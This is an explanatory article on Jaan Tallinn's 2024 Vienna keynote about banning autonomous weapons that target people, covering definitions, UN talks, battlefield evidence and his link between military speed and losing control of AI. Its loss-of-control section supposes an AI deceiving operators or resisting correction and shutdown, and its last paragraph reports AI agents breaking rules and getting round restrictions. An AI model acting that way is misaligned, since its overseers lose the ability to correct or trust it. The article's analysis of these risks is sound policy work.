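# Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Vienna keynote on autonomous weapons and losing control of AI

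## What was the Vienna conference, and why did Jaan Tallinn open it?

On 29 and 30 April 2024 the Austrian foreign ministry held an international conference in the Hofburg, the former imperial palace in Vienna, and called it "Humanity at the Crossroads: Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation". Diplomats had spent ten years discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva without agreeing on a treaty, and Austria wanted to build support for one. The keynote speaker was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and now funds work on the dangers of advanced AI. He called for a ban on weapons that choose human targets, and warned that people who hand decisions to machines for the sake of speed give up control well beyond the battlefield.

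### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force without further human intervention. Austria gave almost exactly this definition in its submission to the UN Secretary-General after the conference. It also proposed dropping the word "lethal", which is common in UN documents, because the laws of war protect civilians against injury as well as death.

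The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold those laws, explains how such a weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The weapon carries a "target profile", a general description of what it should attack, such as the shape, speed or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. It strikes when its sensors detect heat, movement, sound or electromagnetic signals that match the profile. The person who switched it on therefore cannot say beforehand who or what will set it off, or exactly when and where.

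The American Patriot air-defence missile meets the definition of an autonomous weapon in only one of its two modes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes both. In manual mode, a human operator engages the target that the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon. It still counts as one when an operator watches and can call off a strike, so long as it needs no human input to fire.

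The definition doesn't require AI either. The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, alongside guns that shoot down incoming missiles at close range and some loitering munitions, which hover over an area before diving on a target. Apart from mines, armed forces have mostly used AWS against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a human supervisor. The ICRC worries that armies are loosening these limits while they bring AI into targeting and develop swarms. Blanchard and Bruun find that the policy debate is mainly about machine learning that would let a weapon operate in open, changing surroundings and pick out individual people. An AWS designed or used to target people is an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, the kind Tallinn most wanted banned.

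A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because, although it may navigate by itself, human operators select its targets and fire its weapons. The ICRC's older *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A* draws this contrast but treats drones as a separate class, which is no longer quite accurate. In more recent guidance, the ICRC notes that some drones could have functions that make them autonomous weapons. The classification therefore depends on who or what selects the target, regardless of the aircraft's appearance.

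Software that only recommends targets, known as a decision support system, also falls outside it. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how an error leads to harm. An AWS that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only if a person accepts the recommendation and acts on it. In practice, that protection can weaken because people tend to trust automated outputs over their own judgement and may end up approving whatever the software recommends.

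News coverage of the Vienna conference often conflated autonomous weapons with software that supports human targeting decisions. *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine* (Tirone, 2024) covered the opening day alongside algorithms that were already helping military planners in Ukraine and Gaza. But Blanchard and Bruun class the Israeli targeting software reportedly used in Gaza as decision support. A treaty based on the Austrian or ICRC definition of autonomous weapons would not, by itself, cover it.

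### Ten years of talks in Geneva

States began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its members add protocols for particular weapons. Campaigners' favorite precedent is Protocol IV, which banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. For autonomous weapons, the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016 and adopted eleven guiding principles, but no protocol. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat who takes part in the talks, recounts their history in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

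Bilgeri puts much of the blame on the CCW's consensus rule, which lets one state block a decision that all the others support. He does not say which states have done so. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, names Russia and the United States among the countries that oppose legally binding limits and have held up progress.

The talks did produce a rough design for a treaty. Many participants came to favour a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Austria's version would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that select and engage people in a manner that violates human dignity, the principles of humanity or the public conscience. All other autonomous weapons would stay legal under rules that secure "meaningful human control". For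 Austria, this means that the user has to understand how the weapon functions and assess the setting in which it will operate. The user may then have to limit how long it runs, the area it covers, the number of strikes and the types of target.

The ICRC would go further than Austria and ban every AWS designed or used to target humans directly, regardless of how it does so. Under Austria's wording, unlike the ICRC's, a government could still argue that its own anti-personnel system respects human dignity. Tallinn's position was close to the ICRC's.

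In July 2023, outside the CCW, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a 2026 deadline for states to conclude negotiations on a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. He did so in a policy brief called the "New Agenda for Peace", according to Human Rights Watch (2023). On 5 October 2023 he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the deadline in the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* and asked states to launch the negotiations. They called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". They also singled out weapons controlled by machine learning as unacceptably dangerous, arguing that nobody can predict what such software will do. In August 2026 the two leaders were still asking for negotiations to begin, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

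Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto and countries outside the 126-party CCW can take part. Austria and other states proposed resolution 78/241, which the Assembly adopted on 22 December 2023. The Future of Life Institute described it as the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Accounts of the result differ because states voted twice. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records that the draft passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The final vote in the full Assembly was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions and 26 members not voting, according to the UN's record of the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). The United States voted in favour, while Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. Niger had opposed the draft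 in committee but abstained in December, as did China, Israel, Iran, Türkiye and others.

The UN General Assembly's text is modest, which makes that American vote less surprising. The Assembly stressed the urgency of the problem, asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, and put the subject on the agenda for its next session. It did not open treaty negotiations, and it even named the CCW expert group as the main place for further work. Russia still objected. According to the UN record of the committee debate, its delegate called the expert group "the only and best forum" and accused the sponsors of undermining it.

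Meanwhile, the United States, Britain and several other US allies preferred a voluntary political declaration to a treaty. The State Department published the declaration, on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, in November 2023. It accepts that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses under a responsible human chain of command. So in the spring of 2024, a government that wanted to act could wait for consensus in Geneva, sign up to voluntary principles, or press for a treaty through the General Assembly.

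### Two days in the Hofburg

Austria was pressing for the treaty. An earlier speech in the Austrian Parliament had set out a plan for a Vienna conference to start a process like those that led to the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone then held regional meetings, and Bilgeri describes Vienna as their culmination. On 17 April 2024, less than two weeks before the conference opened, the Austrian Parliament adopted an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a binding instrument. *Vienna Conference*, an account by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, presents the meeting as a chance to move the debate forward outside the deadlocked CCW.

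By Austria's count, more than 1,000 people took part, including delegates from 144 states, which made it the largest gathering so far on autonomous weapons. Vindobona's *Vienna Conference Ended with Call for Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) gives lower figures of more than 900 representatives from 142 countries. Both country counts exceed the membership of the CCW. Russia, China and the United States all sent speakers to the session for general statements, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. India, which had voted against the UN resolution, is not on that list.

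Tallinn spoke fourth at the conference, although Vindobona's *Vienna Hosts Major International Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), published the day before, announced that his keynote would open it. Verena Gleitsmann, who moderated the first panel, welcomed the delegates. Alexander Schallenberg, the Austrian foreign minister, gave the opening remarks, and Monsignor Giuseppe Francone spoke for the Holy See. Tallinn followed with the only speech the programme called a keynote.

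Tallinn stayed on stage for the panel that followed, "Humanity at a Crossroads with AWS: Are we losing human control?" The other panellists were Spoljaric, Schallenberg, the foreign ministers of Bangladesh and Costa Rica, and a state secretary from Norway. Tallinn was the only one who represented neither a government nor the Red Cross. The provisional programme, preserved in the Vienna Conference's *Humanity at the Crossroads*, instead listed a high-level panel on "The need for regulation – action – partnership" and did not yet include Tallinn.

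A second high-level panel discussed how to move forward politically. Four expert panels then covered the technology and the future shape of conflict; human control and accountability under the law; human dignity and the ethics of algorithms; and the effect of these weapons on "future human-technology relations". The organisers planned for the last panel to draw lessons from autonomy and AI in civilian life. The conference ended with statements from the floor and a Chair's Summary, which Austria sent to the Secretary-General for the report the General Assembly had requested.

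### An AI-risk funder at a disarmament meeting

Tallinn's public career has little to do with arms control. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023) describes him as a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa. He invested early in DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought, and served as a director. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. He also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety and has advised the European Commission on AI. The role closest to disarmament on this list is his place on the Board of Sponsors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal that grew out of the nuclear debate.

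This made him an odd choice for the main speech. People who worry about existential risk from AI are mostly thinking of very capable general systems, which companies build and which need not be weapons. They fear a loss of control of AI, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop such systems. Diplomats in the CCW have worried about a narrower loss of control over the use of force, in which nobody decides or can foresee whom a weapon will attack. Even a landmine with no computer can cause that, and the expert group has mostly declined to treat AI as an essential feature of an AWS. A treaty also needs definitions that a military lawyer can apply to existing equipment, and warnings about future AI do not provide them. But Austria had put both the loss of human control and the wider relations between people and technology on its programme, so a speaker who connected them was on topic.

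Austria's submission to the UN does not mention Tallinn, and the government did not explain why it invited him in either the submission or the provisional programme. It wrote that the tech sector should be a partner in regulation, but did not connect that remark with him.

His link to the treaty campaign, through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is much clearer. In *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons*, a newsletter from the weeks after the conference, FLI said it had supported and attended the West African meeting in Sierra Leone that April. It had also launched a database of autonomous weapons that armed forces develop, buy or deploy, which the ICRC now cites, and was looking for someone to build demonstrations of autonomous drone swarms. It urged readers to send their views to the Secretary-General and offered feedback on drafts. FLI slightly overstated the role of the Secretary-General's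 report, writing that it would help states begin formal negotiations. The General Assembly had asked for the report only "for further discussion".

FLI was one of several organisations active around the conference. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, held a civil society forum in Vienna the day before with the Austrian Red Cross and the Dutch peace organisation PAX. FLI was unusually well placed on the official programme. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sat on the second high-level panel beside the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, spoke on the last expert panel. Aguirre called the CCW process "a dead end" because of the consensus rule and wanted states to negotiate a new treaty in the General Assembly. The programme listed Aguirre and Javorsky under FLI but Tallinn as a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, so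 a delegate who knew him only from that page would have taken him for someone from a university with no stake in the campaign.

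## Why did Tallinn say that more accurate weapons would not solve the problem?

Tallinn objected that an accurate weapon is useful to whoever owns it, and some owners will want to massacre people. Reliable autonomous weapons would therefore make genocide and targeted killing easier. He also raised the more familiar objection that AI makes mistakes, so unreliable weapons would kill the wrong people and might start a war by accident. For both reasons, he wanted states to ban machines that select human targets, however good they become.

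### What survives of the speech

The complete speech seems to be public only as video. FLI posted what it called the full keynote on X on 30 April 2024, and The Decoder illustrated its article *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"* with an image from the Austrian foreign ministry's YouTube footage of the conference. The only written excerpts are the passages that journalists quoted. DailyAI has the longest series of these, starting with a warning about promises of precision, followed by two examples of AI error, and then accidental war, genocide and arms races. Tallinn probably spoke in that order, though he may have said much more between the quoted passages.

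Tallinn's call for a ban is known only from paraphrase. The Decoder reports that he warned about autonomous weapons, "especially those that can target humans", and wanted "them" banned, which could mean all autonomous weapons or only the anti-personnel ones. The narrower reading is more likely, since Article 36 recalls that the keynote stressed the targeting of people as the most pressing ethical issue. Austria then included that point in its Chair's Summary.

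Some of his other remarks may come from the panel or from interviews. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that Silicon Valley's incentives "might not be aligned with the rest of humanity", but does not give the occasion. It is also unclear where he called the CCW "completely paralysed", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons*, or where he gave the warning about speed and control that Ermert paraphrases in *More speed required in regulating autonomous weapons systems*.

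### If the weapons make mistakes

In the keynote, Tallinn asked delegates to "be wary of those who promise precision and predictability" in AI systems. A weapon can be precise, hitting what it is meant to hit, without being predictable enough for its user to foresee what it will do. According to Ermert, Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36, told the conference that an attacker need not understand every algorithm but must be able to judge what the weapon can do in a particular situation. A weapon with an excellent average record could still fail that test, because the average is a poor guide to how it will behave on the street where a commander is about to use it.

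Tallinn gave two examples of error, both from civilian life. The Jerusalem Post's *Austria concerned of 'killer robots,' urges for immediate regulation* quotes him as saying that AI had misrecognised "a referee's bald head as a football" and that self-driving cars "unable to recognize jaywalking" had killed pedestrians.

The football story matches an incident in October 2020 at the Scottish club Inverness Caledonian Thistle. The club streamed a game with an automatic camera that was meant to follow the ball but kept swinging to an assistant referee's bald head. The driving example best fits the death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian,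 because the designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The safety driver, who could have braked, was looking at a phone.

I expect these civilian failures to be a better guide to the kinds of error autonomous weapons will make than to how often they will make them. We can't infer much about the accuracy of a military system in 2026 from a cheap sports camera and a prototype car from 2018. Armed forces can also confine a weapon to open sea or empty airspace, where there is less to confuse it. But both failures happened when the software encountered something its makers had not prepared it for. War produces many such surprises, and an enemy will also try to fool the sensors.

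Silicon UK reported the speech alongside new investigations by the US road safety regulator into driver-assistance features from Ford and Tesla, which may have contributed to several fatal accidents. Those features need an attentive driver, so they are more relevant to weapons that a human supervises. Human supervision did not prevent a fatal error in March 2003, when the software of an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both airmen.

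Tallinn also claimed that accidental errors have "the potential to spark the kinds of wars that should never be waged". A government whose ship or aircraft comes under fire may not be able to tell whether the attack was ordered or caused by a software fault, and may retaliate before anyone can explain. This is plausible, but deadly mistakes do not always lead to war. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and the two countries did not go to war over it.

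The autonomous weapons most likely to start an accidental war between two states are those that fire at aircraft, missiles and ships. The ban on anti-personnel weapons that Tallinn emphasised would leave them in service. Rules on where and for how long armed forces may use them would do more to prevent such a war.

### What the battlefield evidence shows

The most detailed account of AI errors in choosing human targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said a sample check had found that about one in ten names was wrong. At that rate, around 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. The officers also said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied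 using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The Jerusalem Post reported that the United States was looking into a media report on Israel's use of AI to find bombing targets.

The officers' account of Lavender is evidence for Tallinn's distrust of machine accuracy. But Lavender was a decision-support system, so even a fully accurate account of it wouldn't show how an autonomous weapon performs.

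Diplomats told reporters in Vienna that some drones in Ukraine find their own way to their target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Ermert describes software upgrades that also give the jammed drone the final decision on what to destroy. If the drone only tracks a tank the pilot has already picked, a human selected the target, but a drone that is allowed to choose another tank meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That explains the technology's appeal, but the hit rate does not measure how often drones strike the right thing.

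Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of drone they are looking at. In her Vienna speech, Spoljaric called reports of autonomous weapons in current conflicts "difficult to verify definitively" (ICRC, 2024). This was still true two years later, when Munro and Hehir (2026) explained in *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!*, written for FLI, that only the armed force itself can confirm how much autonomy it used. Observers have to work from clues such as swarms, attacks without a stable data link or GPS signal, and an unusual number of strikes. The United States and Israel said they had carried out 4,000 strikes in four days in Iran in 2026, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against Islamic State. Munro and Hehir attribute this pace to AI-enabled targeting, but observers cannot tell from the total alone who or what chose each target.

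They also point to an investigation by *The Independent* and Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties. It found what they describe as the first government confirmation that an AI-enabled attack had killed a civilian, in Iraq in 2024. One confirmed death is not enough to calculate an error rate, and it does not show whether the AI, the intelligence or the people involved were at fault.

### If the weapons work

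Tallinn said that weapons able to "perfectly distinguish between humans" would make it "significantly easier to carry out genocides and targeted killings" aimed at people with specific characteristics. The published passages do not explain how, but the mechanism can be inferred. Weiss, in *At the Crossroads*, notes that an autonomous weapon may use facial recognition to find a match for its target profile. Someone could build that profile from dissidents' faces, or from clothing and features typical of an ethnic group. Mass killing has usually required many people to find and kill the victims, and some of those people refuse, warn the victims or testify afterwards. Autonomous weapons would let a small group kill on that scale without needing so many people to take part.

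A weapon would not need perfect accuracy to be useful for genocide. Sensors cannot measure ethnicity or religion directly, so it would have to rely on signs such as dress, language or location, and would often be wrong. A government bent on genocide might not care. Munro and Hehir reported that delegates at the West African conference in Freetown that April worried about training data made up mainly of pictures of white soldiers. Weapons trained on such data could be especially bad at telling African civilians from combatants, but still good enough for someone who wanted to kill both. The same imperfect weapon could therefore cause both accidental deaths and deliberate massacres, even if the perfect one Tallinn imagined were never built.

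The weaker part of his claim is "significantly easier". In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered hundreds of thousands of people in about a hundred days, largely with machetes and using identity cards that stated ethnicity to identify victims. A regime that can recruit enough willing killers may gain little from autonomous weapons. They would matter more to a regime that cannot trust its soldiers, or to a small armed group. They could also make assassinations much more secret, since victims and witnesses may be unable to tell who sent the weapon.

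Unlike the argument about accidental war, this one concerns only weapons that target people. Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, drew the distinction in Vienna: "We need more Iron Domes, not more Lavenders". Iron Dome is Israel's system for shooting down rockets, and making it more accurate would not help anyone hunt an ethnic group. A ban would have to reflect that difference. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, advised states to regulate functions instead of listing weapons, because a list could wrongly brand a Patriot battery a "killer robot". For Tallinn's purposes, the function to prohibit is selecting people as targets.

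### The case for precision

Supporters of autonomous weapons can answer that Tallinn compared them with the wrong thing. The alternative to an imperfect machine is often a frightened 20-year-old with a rifle, or an inaccurate artillery shell. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to shoot first to save itself, and it feels no desire for revenge. If such a weapon killed half as many civilians as the soldiers it replaced, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Klare reports that the US State Department's declaration of November 2023 rests on a more modest claim, that such weapons have legitimate battlefield uses as long as armed forces comply with international law.

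That law already covers both of Tallinn's dangers. International humanitarian law forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, and the Genocide Convention of 1948 forbids genocide with any weapon. Estonia (2019), Tallinn's country, told the CCW expert group that the need for human control "does not arise from any discrete rule of international law". Estonia still wanted humans to keep ultimate control, but as a practical way to keep the use of force lawful. On this view, a machine that could reliably follow the law would remove much of the reason for a ban.

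Accounts of Norway's position in Vienna differ. Munro and Hehir complained in May 2024 that Norway had, like Russia, called existing law sufficient. According to Computer Weekly, the Norwegian state secretary said that existing law applies but that states need one new instrument to clarify how it applies and another to ban weapons outside any human control. Spoljaric likewise accepted that the Geneva Conventions bind all states but still asked for explicit bans. Moyes told Weiss that the existing rules may not be enough because they assume that people make the decisions and that courts can hold those people responsible.

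Tallinn's argument about genocide is the better reply to Arkin because it holds even if Arkin is right about the technology. A robot that follows its instructions without fear or anger would kill civilians for a murderous army as reliably as it would spare them for a lawful one. Even with better sensors, whether such robots reduce civilian deaths depends on who gives the instructions.

But the reply does not show that a ban would stop the murderous army. A government prepared to break the Genocide Convention would hardly respect a treaty on drones. According to Computer Weekly, Spoljaric answered a similar worry by saying that the treaties on mines and chemical weapons save lives even though some states never ratified them. A ban could make anti-personnel autonomous weapons harder to buy and more shameful to own. It would work less well if a software update could let a lawful anti-vehicle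 drone attack people.

A regime could also get round a ban by having software compile the list of victims and ordering soldiers or drone pilots to kill them. It would still need those soldiers and pilots to obey, and they might refuse. The case for banning even a very accurate weapon depends heavily on how much protection that possibility gives, which is the hardest thing to estimate in Tallinn's argument.

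## How did he connect autonomous weapons to losing control of AI, and does the link hold?

Tallinn connected autonomous weapons to losing control of AI through military competition. He argued that armed forces hand decisions to machines because machines are faster, and that a country in such a race finds it hard to slow down AI even when it has good reason to. Only part of this argument appears in the reports from Vienna, and the rest comes mainly from an interview he gave eight months earlier. The link is real but weak. Military rivalry does make governments less willing to restrain AI, but weapons that choose human targets are a small part of that rivalry, so banning them would leave most of the pressure in place.

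### Two kinds of control

Spoljaric warned the conference of "a loss of control over the use of force" if states put no limits on autonomous weapons. In the speech, which the ICRC published, she asked how a user who cannot foresee a strike could judge whether it would do excessive harm to civilians. Schallenberg meant the same kind of control when he said that humans must keep the decision about who lives and who dies. A two-tier treaty can address this loss of control fairly directly, for instance by limiting how long a weapon may run.

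Tallinn also fears losing control of AI itself. He explained this fear to Steve Clemons on Al Jazeera's programme *The Bottom Line*, in an interview that Semafor's *Does artificial intelligence pose a risk to humans?* carried on 20 August 2023. HotHardware's *Skype Founding Engineer Warns Of A Skynet AI Arms Race* has the fullest quotations. He said that humans rather than chimpanzees run the planet because humans are more intelligent, and that people are now racing to give that advantage to machines. If a system could plan better than the people in charge of it, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and limits on a drone's flight time would not help.

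Either kind of loss of control can happen without the other. A crude drone that attacks the wrong village is beyond its user's control for an hour, but its makers can rewrite the software the next day. If an AI system deceived the company running it, that would be a loss of control of AI even if the system had nothing to do with weapons. The title of Tallinn's Vienna panel, "Are we losing human control?", fits both kinds, and so do some of the remarks that reporters attributed to him.

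### What the Vienna reports support

Ermert's report contains the remark that comes closest to linking autonomous weapons with losing control of AI. Tallinn warned that by advocating more speed through AI, people increasingly give up control, "and not just in conflicts". The wording is Ermert's, translated from a German article. It could describe a machine takeover, but it fits something milder just as well, such as a bank that lets software approve loans because checking each one takes too long.

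According to DailyAI, Tallinn also urged caution in the keynote about relying on AI's accuracy "whether in the military or civilian sectors". That warning is about errors, which can occur even when people still control the system. For example, a carmaker can recall a self-driving car that overlooks pedestrians.

The Decoder reports that Tallinn sees autonomous weapons as an existential threat, which in his field means one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. The article doesn't quote him saying this or explain why he thinks so. Small drones could kill enormous numbers of people, but it is hard to see how they would kill everyone. Nuclear war is a more plausible way for that to happen. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that the rush to develop autonomous weapons and the use of AI in nuclear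 command systems both increase the danger of nuclear war. Tallinn may instead have meant that autonomous weapons would hasten a loss of control of AI.

Strong language was common at the time. The conference's closing summary referred to "a very dangerous path for the future of humanity", according to AFP's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024). In December 2023, *The Pentagon's Rush to Deploy AI-Enabled Weapons Is Going to Kill Us* (Klare, 2023) discussed American plans for such weapons alongside experts' warnings of human extinction.

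*AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes* (Tirone, 2024) connects Tallinn's remark about Silicon Valley's incentives to the money that firms make by promoting AI, which Tallinn thought made killer robots harder to control as conflicts spread. AI researchers often use "aligned" to describe a machine's goals, but here it describes the incentives of businesses that profit from selling AI and bear few of the consequences when someone misuses it.

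He probably made the remark on stage, though the evidence is inconclusive. Bloomberg's *AI Faces Its ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ During Killer Robot Arms Race* (2024) was published on 29 April, the day of both the keynote and the panel. The article says that Alexander Kmentt, Austria's top disarmament official, spoke in an interview, but doesn't say this of Tallinn. DailyAI prints the remark separately from its keynote quotations, which slightly suggests that he made it during the panel.

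### The argument in steps

Pieced together from Vienna and from other occasions, the argument runs like this:

1. Armed forces gain an advantage over their rivals by deciding faster, and AI lets them do so. Tallinn spoke about speed in Vienna. The part about rivals comes from Al Jazeera, where he said that a country in an arms race has to go "where the strategic advantage is".
2. Each gain in speed removes a point at which a person could have checked or stopped the decision. This is the likeliest meaning of the Vienna remark that Ermert reports.
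3. Military competition makes it harder to hold back AI development in general. Tallinn said this on Al Jazeera: with AI in the military, "you are in a literal arms race" and lack "much maneuvering room". The nearest line from the keynote is "Stepping out of an arms race requires courage and foresight", which leaves open whether he meant a race in weapons or in AI.
4. Companies and governments then deploy more capable systems before anyone knows how to control them. No reported passage from Vienna contains this claim. It follows from his wider fear that people are racing to hand their advantage to machines.

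In the quoted parts of the keynote, Tallinn says that an arms race is dangerous, but he does not explain how a race in drones could end with humans losing control of AI.

### How the arms-race argument changed

The arms-race argument goes back at least to July 2015, when AI researchers presented an open letter on autonomous weapons, which FLI helped to organise, at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tallinn signed it, according to CSER, the Cambridge centre he co-founded (*Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons*, 2015). A day after the launch, Tegmark counted more than 1,700 researchers and 11,000 other signatories (*Open letter on AI weapons*, 2015).

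The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter*, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2015, argues largely from cost. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons do not need rare and expensive materials. The signatories predicted that once one major power pushed ahead, the others would follow, mass production would make the weapons cheap, and terrorists and dictators would get hold of them. They expected autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Tallinn made a similar prediction on Al Jazeera, describing swarms of miniature drones that anyone with money could release anonymously.

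In that letter, an "AI arms race" means a race to build weapons. The signatories did not mention losing control of AI. They even worried that killer robots would provoke a public backlash against AI and deprive society of its benefits. By March 2023, FLI was asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In an interview that August, Tallinn connected the weapons race to this newer concern. He argued that besides being dangerous in itself, the race would leave nobody able to slow AI down.

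### Does speed cost control?

The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists speed among armed forces' reasons for buying autonomous weapons, along with efficiency and fewer casualties among their own soldiers. Speed matters most against incoming missiles, where a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives. It matters less when the target is a person, because an army hunting a militant often has hours or days. In Ukraine, drones finish attacks without an operator mainly because of jamming rather than a need for speed. Tallinn's point about speed therefore applies best to defensive weapons, which a ban on targeting people would not affect.

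At an Estonian defence panel in February 2026, Herwin Meerveld argued that the causation runs the other way. According to TalTech's *Who makes the decision on the battlefield*, he said that war is already fast and unpredictable, which pushes the people fighting it to look for technological help. Both accounts may be true, since faster weapons on one side make the war faster for the other.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, agrees with Tallinn about where they are heading. In October 2025 he told Luisa Rodriguez that the incentives for speed would eventually push humans "out of the loop". He saw armed forces moving slowly towards a "battlefield singularity", when war moves too fast for human thought. But he expected the change to take decades, and people still steered most drones remotely.

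The 80,000 Hours podcast interview also discussed a possible "flash war", in which machines escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. The name alludes to the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent before they largely recovered, all within about half an hour. The crash is a good civilian example of what Tallinn seems to have meant by "not just in conflicts". Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but there is no comparable body that can stop both armies in a war.

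Handing a decision to a machine doesn't always mean giving up control, though. Benjamin Tallis, who works for the German defence company Helsing but was speaking for himself, argued this in EuroDIG's *Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He said that military command has always meant delegating limited tasks, and that armies now delegate some of them to machines. He thought that autonomy would mean only this kind of delegation until the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can, and that this was still a long way off.

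Machines that act faster than people don't always reduce human control. Anti-lock brakes, for example, react faster than any driver and give the driver more control of the car. People lose control when they cannot foresee what a machine will do or have no time to stop it. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist on the TalTech panel, described a case in which a human formally remains part of the decision but no longer has the time or ability to intervene. Tallinn's warning holds for cases like that, but not for systems like anti-lock brakes.

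### Do armies make AI harder to restrain?

The claim that military competition makes AI harder to restrain has more evidence now than in 2024. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. That summer the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The clearest test came in February 2026. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for many purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful uses by 27 February. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In a statement for FLI that day, Tegmark argued that nobody's safety or rights should depend on rules a company sets for itself, and asked lawmakers to write the limits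 into law.

A government had punished a company for keeping a safety limit, and a competitor had stepped in, as one would expect from Tallinn's remark about "maneuvering room." But the match is imperfect. OpenAI said that its agreement contained similar limits, which would mean that competition had not simply removed them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He said that today's models were too unreliable for them, and Tallinn had said in Vienna that this objection was not enough.

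The dispute was also about how the Pentagon could use an existing model, so it does not show that military demand led anyone to train a more powerful one sooner. Commercial rivalry explains more of the push to train more powerful models. Scharre told Rodriguez that AI makes up about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, and he saw countries competing to adopt the technology more than running an arms race.

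In New Delhi in 2026, Tallinn himself named a different risk as the most pressing, the unchecked race between laboratories towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That race does not require armies to take part. He called for a slowdown and more transparency, and noted that private investors now had limited influence, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

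Military interest could still matter more than the military's share of the budget suggests. A government that sees AI as a source of military advantage will hesitate to limit its development, since it would have to trust its rivals to do the same. It also has reasons to classify research and restrict who may work on it, and fewer outsiders would then be able to find out that a system was unsafe.

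Developers have already sometimes deployed systems they cannot fully control. AI companies have reported cases in which their agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke rules or got round restrictions. None of these cases amounts to humanity losing control of AI. They also came from civilian development, so companies can evidently release agents that misbehave even without a weapons race.

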